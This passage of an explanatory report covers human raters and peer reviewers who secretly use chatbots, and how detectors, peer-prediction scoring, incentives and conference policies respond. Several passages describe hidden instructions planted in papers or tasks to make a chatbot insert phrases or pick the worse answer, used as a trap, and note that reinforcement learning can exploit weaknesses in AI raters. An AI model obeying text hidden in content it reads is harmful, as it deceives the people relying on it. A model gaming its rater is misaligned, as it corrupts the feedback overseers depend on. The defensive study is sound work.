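Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations when covert use is rare. Suppose that a check catches 90% of chatbot answers and wrongly flags 0.6% of honest ones:

| Share of answers that come from a chatbot | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 1% | 60% |

A precision figure from a test with many chatbot answers will be too high for a project with few. An honest rater's risk of being wrongly flagged also grows with the amount they write. If a detector wrongly flags 4% of passages and its errors are independent, a rater who writes 20 honest critiques has a 56% chance of at least one false flag. If the error rate is 0.6%, the chance is 11%. A developer that dismisses people after a single flag would lose many of its most productive honest raters.

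Researchers already penalise workers on weak evidence. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen signs of chatbot use, 28 cited an AI-like writing style and 28 cited unusually fast work. Speed is a doubtful sign, because Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users were, if anything, slower than the others. Seventeen of the 44 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment. Only five had used detection software, which the rules for reviewers on OpenAI projects forbid.

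A fairer procedure is to treat a flag as a reason to investigate. Prolific tells participants that a flag is a signal for the researcher to review, and that they can contest a rejection by writing to the researcher. But it also imposes temporary restrictions on taking studies, which its support staff cannot lift.

Monitoring affects every rater, including the honest ones. Keystroke logs can capture text a rater typed and then deleted, and screen recordings can capture private messages. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to log only patterns such as typing or pasting, never sensitive content, and warns that methods based on internet addresses may conflict with EU data protection rules. Prolific says its check for chatbot use doesn't read participants' answers. However, a more limited record makes it harder for an accused rater or an outside reviewer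 to establish what happened.

### Why a click is harder to check

When annotators vote by clicking, a text detector has no writing to examine, and a vote for answer A is the same whether the annotator or a chatbot chose it.

Keystroke tools are not much better for pairwise comparisons, because an honest rater doesn't type anything either. Prolific limits its check for chatbot use to free-text questions, while its check for automated agents covers all question types. A developer could record copying, tab switching and the time spent on each pair. But an honest rater may switch tabs to check a fact, or spend two seconds on an easy comparison and ten minutes on a hard one.

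A developer could ask raters to explain their choices in writing and check the explanations for signs of chatbot use. But the extra work gives raters another reason to use a chatbot, and a rater may make the choice unaided and have a chatbot write the explanation, or do the reverse.

### Scoring raters against one another

One click can't reveal covert use, but hundreds of clicks can. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose belongs to a family called *peer prediction*, which scores people by how their answers relate to other people's when nobody knows the right answers. Ordinary peer prediction rewards agreement, so it also rewards raters who copy the same chatbot. Zhang and colleagues instead reward agreement that an AI's own answers can't explain. For a yes-or-no task, such as whether a comment is toxic, the method works as follows:

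1. The developer has a language model answer the same items, and sorts them into those where the model said yes and those where it said no.
2. For each item a rater answered, the program randomly picks a peer who answered it too. The rater gains a point if their answers match.
3. The program compares the rater's answer with the same peer's answer to a different item from the same group. The rater loses a point if those match, since they could only have matched by chance.
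4. The program averages the points within each group, then combines the two averages in proportion to the size of the groups.

Take the items where the AI says yes, and suppose that two honest raters both say yes to 60% of them, both say no to 20%, and disagree on 20%. They agree 80% of the time. If the disagreements are evenly divided, each rater says yes 70% of the time, so their answers to two different items would match with probability

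$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

An honest rater therefore scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A rater who copies the AI says yes to every item in this group. An honest peer agrees with the copier 70% of the time, whether the program compares their answers on the same item or on different items, so the copier scores 0. Two copiers always agree in both comparisons, so they also score 0.

Suppose the AI says yes to half of all items, and the pattern is reversed for the other half, where honest raters usually say no. The table shows what the AI's answers add by comparing the scores with and without sorting the items by those answers.

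| Rater and peer | Agreement on the same item | Score without sorting | Score with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 80% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| A copier and an honest rater | 70% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Without sorting, two raters who copy the AI's answers get the highest score. Sorting leaves only honest raters with scores above zero, because they noticed something in the items that the AI's answer didn't convey.

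Preference ratings often have five options instead of two. When they do, the program counts two answers as a match if they occur on the same item in the data more often than chance would predict.

### What the method needs and what it misses

The method needs several raters for each item, many items for each rater, and items similar enough to compare. Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the developer would have to pay more raters to label the same pairs.

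The example also depends on the copier's chatbot giving exactly the answers that the developer collected. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on another occasion, so copiers' answers can have something in common that the developer's collected answers don't capture. Zhang and colleagues give a weaker and a stronger condition under which cheating can still be detected. The weaker condition requires that, after the developer accounts for the AI's answers, honest raters' answers are still more closely related to one another than copiers' answers are to each other or to honest raters' answers. This is enough to expose raters who copy or guess on some items and answer honestly on the rest. The stronger condition covers any kind of cheating, and requires the developer's AI answers to explain nearly everything that copiers' answers share with one another and with the truth.

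The researchers checked both conditions on two sets of human labels. In one, five Mechanical Turk workers had judged each of 3,459 social media comments for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. In the other, four people had each compared the two answers in all 10,461 pairs. The researchers added labels from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open-weight models.

The stronger condition failed on both datasets. The weaker one generally held when the developer used the same model as the copiers. The one exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where separate sets of its labels were slightly more closely related to each other than the human experts' labels were (0.256 against 0.225 on the researchers' measure). This matters because GPT-4 was the strongest model tested and RLHF uses this kind of task. Such exceptions could be more or less common with newer models.

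Zhang and colleagues tested their detection method by replacing some human raters with simulated cheats, who copied a model, answered at random, or usually gave the most common answer. On the preference data, with GPT-4 as the copied model, their method scored a randomly chosen human rater above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the best older method. On the toxicity dataset, the figures were between 85% and 94%, only one or two percentage points better than the best alternative. Older methods can do as well or better when few raters copy or when copiers use many different chatbots, because these copiers already stand out from the other raters.

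A developer may not know which chatbot its raters use, so the researchers suggest calculating each rater's score with each of several models' answers and keeping the lowest. Running the model on half the items was usually enough to beat ordinary peer prediction.

The method can't reliably catch a rater who forms an honest opinion and then adjusts it after seeing a chatbot's, because the answer still contains human judgement. It may also miss occasional copying. In the example above, a rater who copies 30% of the time scores 0.15 instead of 0.22. By a rough calculation, an honest rater's score over 180 items could easily vary by 0.09 in either direction, so the occasional copier would be hard to tell from an honest rater.

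A low score also doesn't prove that someone cheated. An honest rater who happens to agree with the AI on every item scores 0, the same as someone who copied the AI's answers. Someone with unusual tastes also scores badly, because peers seldom share their opinions. In the simulations, some human raters scored below the average cheat. A developer could reasonably use the scores to decide whose work to examine, but dismissing everyone with a low score would remove some of the minority opinions that it pays people to provide.

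### Removing the motive

Detection and prevention can also work by changing what raters gain from a chatbot. In the earlier model, covert use pays if the wages for the time saved, $ws$, exceed the expected loss from being caught, $pV$. If a dismissed rater would lose $H$ hours of work at the same wage, then $V = wH$, and the wage cancels out:

$$s > pH$$

Higher pay increases the value of the time saved and the cost of dismissal by the same proportion. It deters covert use only if raters couldn't earn as much elsewhere. Job security has a clearer effect. With a 1% chance of being caught, saving 20 minutes is worth the risk if the rater expects less than about 33 more hours of work. If the rater expects six months of work at 29 hours a week, a one in 2,000 chance is enough to deter them. A developer that offers longer contracts could therefore monitor less, at least where raters think mainly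 about money.

The EPFL experiment offers some indirect support for reducing $s$, the time that a chatbot saves. Across all versions of the task, workers who admitted using AI finished 22% faster than the others, but the difference was not significant in the versions where the team had added an obstacle. Paying by the hour would also remove the financial reward for finishing a task sooner, but workers could still be drawn to chatbots because they make the work easier.

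Bonuses for accuracy are riskier because they may reward people for using covert help where it is available. *ChatBench* (2025) describes a study whose researchers worried that a bonus for correct answers would tempt people to look them up with Google or ChatGPT. They made participants promise not to, and compared accuracy in pilots with and without the bonus to look for suspicious jumps.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that such bonuses also become ineffective as AI improves. Suppose raters can either submit an AI's answer unchanged or work to find its mistakes. The work earns them a bonus only when the AI is wrong. In one simple version of the model, the share of mistakes that a rater finds equals the bonus for a correct answer multiplied by the AI's error rate. To get raters to find half the mistakes, the developer must offer a bonus of 2.5 units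 if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but 50 units if it is wrong 1% of the time. Even under more complicated rules, if pay depends only on accuracy, the necessary amount grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

Their remedy is to plant *sentinel* items, which the developer knows the AI got wrong, and to pay raters a bonus for getting them right. If 5% of items are sentinels and the bonus is 10 units, raters find half the mistakes, however good the AI is. The expected cost is only 0.25 units per item, because the developer pays the bonus on half of the 5%.

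Sentinels work best with sanctioned assistance, because a developer that controls the assistant can insert errors into its answers. Against covert use, the developer would have to find items that the raters' own chatbots get wrong, and these may be unlike the rest of the work. It would also need to know the right answers, which rules out matters of taste. The proof assumes that raters rationally weigh what they stand to gain and lose, and raters must not be able to recognise the sentinels.

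Better task design might reduce the temptation to use chatbots without any of these measures. Many of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues recommended short, meaningful and engaging tasks. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Sulik argues that careless people are a bigger problem than bots, and that making surveys less boring and frustrating would make careless answers much easier to deal with. These suggestions are plausible, but they are opinions from people who run studies. Of the 127 people who described the effects of chatbot use in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, only two said that fair pay, meaningful work or enough time makes chatbot use less common.

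The experimental evidence on incentives is limited. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that only 12 discussed the effects of their incentives. The few that varied incentives had mixed results. In the fact-checking trial by Jain and colleagues, a bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's verdicts. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*, report more encouraging results from a randomised trial of creative writing, in which incentives changed how much AI made people's work alike. But participants had permission to use AI, so the trial doesn't show whether incentives would prevent covert use.

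*Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* registers a planned trial of about 4,000 participants on several platforms, with 24 combinations of base pay, bonuses, prevention tools and sanctions. The design would let researchers compare the effect of higher pay with the effect of making chatbots harder to use.

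## Should those who collect ratings ban chatbots, supply their own, or drop human raters?

The best policy depends on what the ratings are for. Developers have good reason to ban chatbots when they want people's own opinions, and to supply an AI critic when they want people to find bugs in long programs. For routine checks with clear right answers, they may need few human raters. The closest field evidence comes from scientific peer review, where AI conferences have tried several policies on thousands of reviewers.

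### Four policies

People who favour a ban argue that a developer who pays for human judgement should get it. The developer can buy a chatbot's opinion for far less, and needs some purely human labels to check its AI systems against. A ban also protects confidential material, since a rater who pastes an unreleased model's answers into another company's chatbot may be giving them to a competitor. Mercor bans language models in its contracts. The EPFL experiment showed that even imperfect enforcement can reduce chatbot use.

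Supporters of an official assistant argue that when answers are too hard for raters to judge well alone, a ban keeps the raters independent but leaves their mistakes uncorrected. A developer that supplies the assistant can test it, limit it to pointing out flaws, log every exchange and keep some raters working without it. Those who use it all get the same help, whether or not they can afford a subscription.

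A third group would let raters use any tool if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, required this of its reviewers in 2026. The policy treats raters as professionals and gives honest ones no reason to hide which tools they use. In a survey for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), some reviewers argued that unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

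Supporters of AI raters would have the developer run the chatbot directly. If raters secretly send their tasks to one anyway, the developer may as well choose the model, pay the lower price and know where the labels came from. AI raters can also read material that would distress a person. People would write the principles the AI applies and check samples of its work.

### Where AI raters came from

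Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI* in 2022 to reduce its need for human labels on harmful content. The method has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer according to a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, generally called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, an AI compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a principle. The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, which serves as the reward model does in RLHF. Anthropic's original experiments used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness.

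Later methods kept that mixture. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model from Meta that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. A language model wrote several critiques of both answers in a pair and gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. The team kept the pair only if the preferred answer had the higher average score, then trained the reward model on the best critiques or on summaries of them. The resulting model was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than ordinary reward models and AI judges.

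No person wrote those critiques, but for most subjects the team used human preference labels to decide which ones to keep. For mathematics, the team could instead identify the better solution by checking its final answer. DeepSeek went further and eventually stopped using human annotators for mathematical proofs.

AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still use human reviewers. AI feedback seems to have replaced human feedback most where developers can check answers or state clear principles, but companies publish too little about their training data to show how they divide the work between people and AI.

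### Supplying critics while banning chatbots

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help its raters, yet contractors on its projects have lost work for using AI. These policies are compatible because OpenAI can check and record the help CriticGPT gives, but not the help raters get from private chatbots.

A company that bans chatbots but supplies its own AI assistant would contradict itself if it justified the ban by claiming that AI help always damages human judgement. It would also be inconsistent if it trusted its own assistant without testing it, since that assistant can mislead raters just as a private chatbot can.

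The ban on Grammarly and AI translation for reviewers on OpenAI projects is harder to defend on these grounds. A company worried about unrecorded changes to wording could supply its own grammar checker and translation tool and save the text from before and after each use. This would remove one innocent reason for breaking the rules and do little harm to the data.

### An official assistant at ICLR 2025

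In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested an official assistant in a randomised trial covering 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They selected about half of the reviews for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, a system based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticisms, rude remarks and questions that the paper already answered.

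The system used five language models. Two drafted suggestions separately, one merged them, one removed inaccurate or trivial points, and one formatted the rest. The team instructed the system not to propose new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it. Each review cost about 50 cents to process.

In one case, a reviewer asked how well a method worked on Llama, a family of language models. After the assistant flagged that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

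Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect, because the system gave no feedback on 2,692 selected reviews that it rated as already good. Among all selected reviews, the share is at least 22%, more than twice the control group's.

Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, the team chose these 100 from reviews by reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Across the whole trial, being selected for feedback lengthened a review by an average of only 14 words.

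The feedback did not significantly change the scores or the acceptance rate, which was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others. That is reassuring for a conference that wants clearer reviews without letting an AI make its decisions. A developer could use similar feedback to improve raters' written critiques, but it would do little for ordinary preference data, which contain only raters' choices.

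In surveys and interviews for *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), reviewers who had received AI feedback reported gains in efficiency but worried about fairness and accountability.

AAAI, another AI conference, gave AI a larger role in 2026 by adding an openly AI-written review to the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But participants thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasize minor problems.

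### How many reviews come from chatbots?

The most widely reported estimate, that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, comes from Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with a new one on the reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference.

| | AI-written | Human-written, AI-refined | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's detector | 24% | 32% | 44% |
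| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors suggest that AI contributed to more than half of the reviews. They disagree about how often it did most of the writing, which a conference needs to know if it allows AI to polish a review but not to write one.

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction on reviews from before ChatGPT and on AI-polished versions of them. Pangram's detector labelled none of the original reviews as AI-written, but it labelled 3.1% of the polished ones that way. At that rate, a conference with 75,000 polished reviews would have more than 2,300 false accusations.

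This error rate explains little of the gap between the two detectors. If 61% of reviews are polished and the detector wrongly labels 3.1% of those as AI-written, the estimate rises by only about two percentage points. Most of the gap must come from heavier rewriting, such as a chatbot expanding a person's notes, or from mistakes by Sem-Detect.

Estimates for other venues have similar problems. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists estimates for 2025 of about 20% at ICLR and 12% at the journal *Nature Communications*. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which covers the same two venues, used a small sample and a detector that could only label reviews "AI" or "human", so it probably misses many reviews that AI only helped to write.

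Some of this use was also permitted, so none of these figures measures covert use. Even specialists read the rules differently. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) say ICLR 2026 allowed AI to write reviews, while Saha and colleagues say it allowed only polishing.

AI-assisted reviews may have affected decisions at ICLR 2024. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared pairs of papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, in which only one paper had received an AI-assisted review. That paper was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted on average, and 4.9 points more likely if its scores were borderline. But the AI-assisted reviews were not randomly assigned, so the paired papers may have differed in ways the matching didn't account for.

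### ICML's ban and its limited permission

ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, prohibited AI in reviewing in 2025 and tried two rules in 2026. Past reviewers were divided, according to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). In a survey with 74 responses, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited AI use.

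ICML's conservative rule barred reviewers from using language models, except those built into search engines or spelling checkers. Under its permissive rule, reviewers could use one to understand the paper, find related work and polish their writing, but they could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses or for a draft review. Authors could require the conservative rule for their own paper if they were willing to review under it themselves.

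To catch rule-breakers, the organisers added instructions to each paper's PDF that human readers wouldn't see. These told a chatbot to include two phrases, chosen at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. The chance of choosing any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both phrases was strong evidence of chatbot use. People then checked every flagged review.

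Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that 506 reviewers under the ban had submitted 795 such reviews. ICML deleted the reviews and removed 51 people who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, because 398 of these reviewers were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false flag at 1 in 10,000, but acknowledged that the trap was easy to avoid and may have caught only the most careless reviewers.

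The flagged reviews made up about 1.5% of those written under the ban. In the anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, which excluded people ICML had already caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. The respondents were volunteers, so the true share could be higher or lower, but the trap clearly missed most offenders.

Of the reviewers assigned to the permissive rule, 36.5% still reported at least one forbidden use. About 24% had asked a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 15% had asked it to identify strengths or weaknesses. Reviewers blamed heavy workloads and uncertainty about what was allowed. A rule that permits a chatbot for one part of a task is hard to enforce, because the reviewer already has it open when the next part begins.

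### What the ban changed

Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of the two rules. Among papers whose authors accepted either rule, ICML moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive rule. It accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive rule, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive rule. The area chairs who oversaw the reviewing rated these reviews very slightly higher, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared randomly assigned reviewers on the same papers.

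The trial shows that the choice of rule had little effect on decisions. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself, because many reviewers used AI under both rules. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram's detector classified 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive rule, a difference of only 13 percentage points. If AI involvement raised a review's score by half a point, that difference in use would raise the average score by 0.065, which is within the trial's margin of error of about 0.07 for that comparison.

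The trial seems more informative if we go by reviewers' own accounts, in which 22.5% used AI under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive rule. With a difference that large, an effect of AI use on scores would probably go undetected only if it were smaller than about 0.1 points. The two measures differ partly because a reviewer can use a model to understand a paper without leaving any trace in the review. A better trial would record how each reviewer actually used AI.

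NeurIPS, another major AI conference, designed such a trial for 2026. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without AI, to use an official assistant freely, or to use it with structured guidance. The system logs all exchanges between reviewers and the assistant, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing what help the reviewer had. Reviewers could still consult a private chatbot, though, and Kim and colleagues cite a workplace study in which employees preferred a commercial tool to the ones their employer had approved.

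### One critique, four similar scores

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tried a different division of labour, with an AI writing the critique and people deciding the score. They chose a paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025 after its four reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. On ICLR's scale, 3 means reject, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it, and 8 means accept. ChatGPT wrote a critique of the paper without a score. Four newly recruited people read this critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

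Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored the four people, pulling their judgements towards the borderline. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, so a chair looking at averages would have noticed little. But their disagreement had almost vanished, which a chair might have mistaken for consensus among independent experts.

The study can't establish that the critique caused the agreement. It covered one paper and had no group of new reviewers working without the critique. The original reviewers were different people, and their scores date from after the authors' reply. Only two of the four new raters consulted the paper. Still, the result resembles that of the larger experiment on vaccine conversations, in which annotators who saw the same AI suggestions agreed with each other far more often.

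All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought the arrangement improved their work. The fourth worried that the critique might be biased. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from its own critique, it gave the paper an 8 and found no problems with the critique.

### How far peer review resembles paid rating

ICML's rate of rule-breaking among peer reviewers can't be used to estimate the rate among paid raters. Reviewers are usually experts who judge a handful of papers and write hundreds of words about each, while paid raters may judge many short answers a day, often for a client whose name they don't know. Most reviewers are also unpaid, so finishing sooner saves them effort but doesn't earn them more.

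The penalties differ too. ICML can reject a reviewer's own papers, which may represent months of work, while a company can only end a rater's contract. More than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers broke the ban anyway, which suggests that a severe penalty does little to deter people who doubt they will be caught. Raters who depend on the income might be more cautious.

ICML's trap relies on text, so it wouldn't work on a click without changes. A developer could instead hide instructions in a few tasks telling a chatbot to recommend the plainly worse answer. If honest raters choose that answer 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, one of them would choose it in four such tasks in a row with probability

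$$0.05^4 = 0.00000625$$

or 1 in 160,000. The developer could therefore accuse a repeat offender with some confidence. A rater who read the answers before following the chatbot's advice would escape, as would one whose chatbot ignored the instructions. Some ICML reviewers already considered hidden instructions obsolete, because newer models can recognise them.

### The case for keeping people

People are useful partly because they make different mistakes from AI. In the Google DeepMind trial, human verdicts on uncertain sentences made the fact-checking more accurate than AI alone. Baumann, Pei and colleagues found something similar when they had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviewers also reused stock questions. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the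 papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%.

A low correlation between AI and human scores could mean that the AI noticed things people missed, or that its scores were poor. The researchers compared both kinds of score with the conference's decisions on 8,015 papers that had both human and AI-written reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. This comparison probably favours people, since most of these papers would have had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average steadier. It also assumes the conference's decisions were correct.

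AI raters may also be easier to exploit. Baumann, Pei and colleagues gave a language model a paper and its AI review and asked for a rewrite. Rewriting raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points without adding any new science. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers on a far larger scale, so it could find similar weaknesses in an AI rater. It can also find weaknesses in human judgement, but a trick that works on one kind of rater may fail on the other.

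The other main argument for keeping human raters is that if developers want a model to act on human values, those values have to come from people, even where an AI is better at working out what follows from them. Sceptics reply that people are inconsistent, and that a capable enough AI could predict what a panel of people would decide. But someone would still have to check the predictions against real decisions, and check again as values change. This is a good reason to keep collecting some human judgements, though not one for every pair of answers.

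Sampura Research, a London nonprofit founded by former Google DeepMind staff, is working on the assumption that people's strengths will complement AI's for many years. It has an initial $11 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It plans to spend its first six months mainly on improving "judges", meaning people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI behaved correctly and as people would want. It also plans a leaderboard to compare judges, and hopes to bring the best methods into AI companies' training and monitoring later. The founders argue that researchers too often replace human judges with AI because it makes experiments faster and cheaper.

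A leaderboard needs agreed answers, which may be hard to find for some subjects Sampura wants to cover, such as cultural bias and emotional dependence on AI companions, because reasonable people disagree about them. A judge that matched the majority perfectly could still fail to reflect a minority view held for good reasons.

Another objection to using human raters is that AI raters already outscore typical human raters on many tasks, including fact-checking and sorting tweets. People can still help where they are right and the AI is wrong, but such cases may be few and hard to identify in advance, as they were in the trial across nine sets of questions. The case for human raters on factual tasks is therefore modest and will weaken as models improve. The argument from authority does not depend on people being more accurate, so better AI does not weaken it in the same way.

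### Comparing the policies

| | Ban chatbots | Supply one logged assistant | Allow any tool, with disclosure | Use AI raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Limited by what people can do alone | Higher if raters can check the help, lower if they copy its errors | Varies with each rater's tool and care | Often above a typical rater's, but AI can be confidently wrong |
| Independence | Highest, if raters comply | Raters may share the assistant's errors | Popular chatbots share errors | Models share errors with each other |
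| Cost | Full price of human work, plus monitoring | Full price of human work, plus building and testing | Full price of human work, with little oversight | Lowest, plus human checks |
| Enforceability | Weak, especially for clicks | Official use is easy to log, private use is not | Depends on honesty | Needed only for the human checks |
| Fairness to raters | Clear rule, but risk of false accusation and no language help | Equal access to help, but more monitoring | Most freedom, but better tools for those who can pay | Removes most of the jobs |

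Disclosure looks weakest as the only policy. Developers learn which labels involved AI only if raters are honest, and raters who expect lower pay or closer scrutiny for disclosing have a reason to stay silent. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in which over half of employees said they had hidden their use of AI. Disclosure would work better alongside an official assistant and a promise that nobody loses pay for reporting outside help.

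A developer can set different policies for different kinds of work. Where it can check answers, it can use AI raters for most items and human raters for the kinds of item they have proved better at judging. For critiques of long or technical answers, it can give raters an AI assistant but keep some working without it. When it collects people's opinions, it needs to ban chatbots and enforce the ban, which is much easier with a small group.

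Suppose a developer needs to know how often people prefer its new model in 10,000 comparisons. At an invented price of $5 per human label, ordinary raters would cost $50,000, and some might secretly use chatbots. If an AI label costs five cents, the developer could have an AI label everything for $500. It could then buy 500 human labels from supervised raters at $20 each and use those to correct the AI's. The total would be $10,500, about a fifth of the original cost, even though each human label costs four times as much.

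The smaller sample could estimate an overall preference to within a few percentage points, but it would be of little use for measuring the preferences of small groups or preferences on unusual topics. The remaining raters could get better pay, enough time for each task and an explanation of why their own opinions matter, but most current raters would lose the work.
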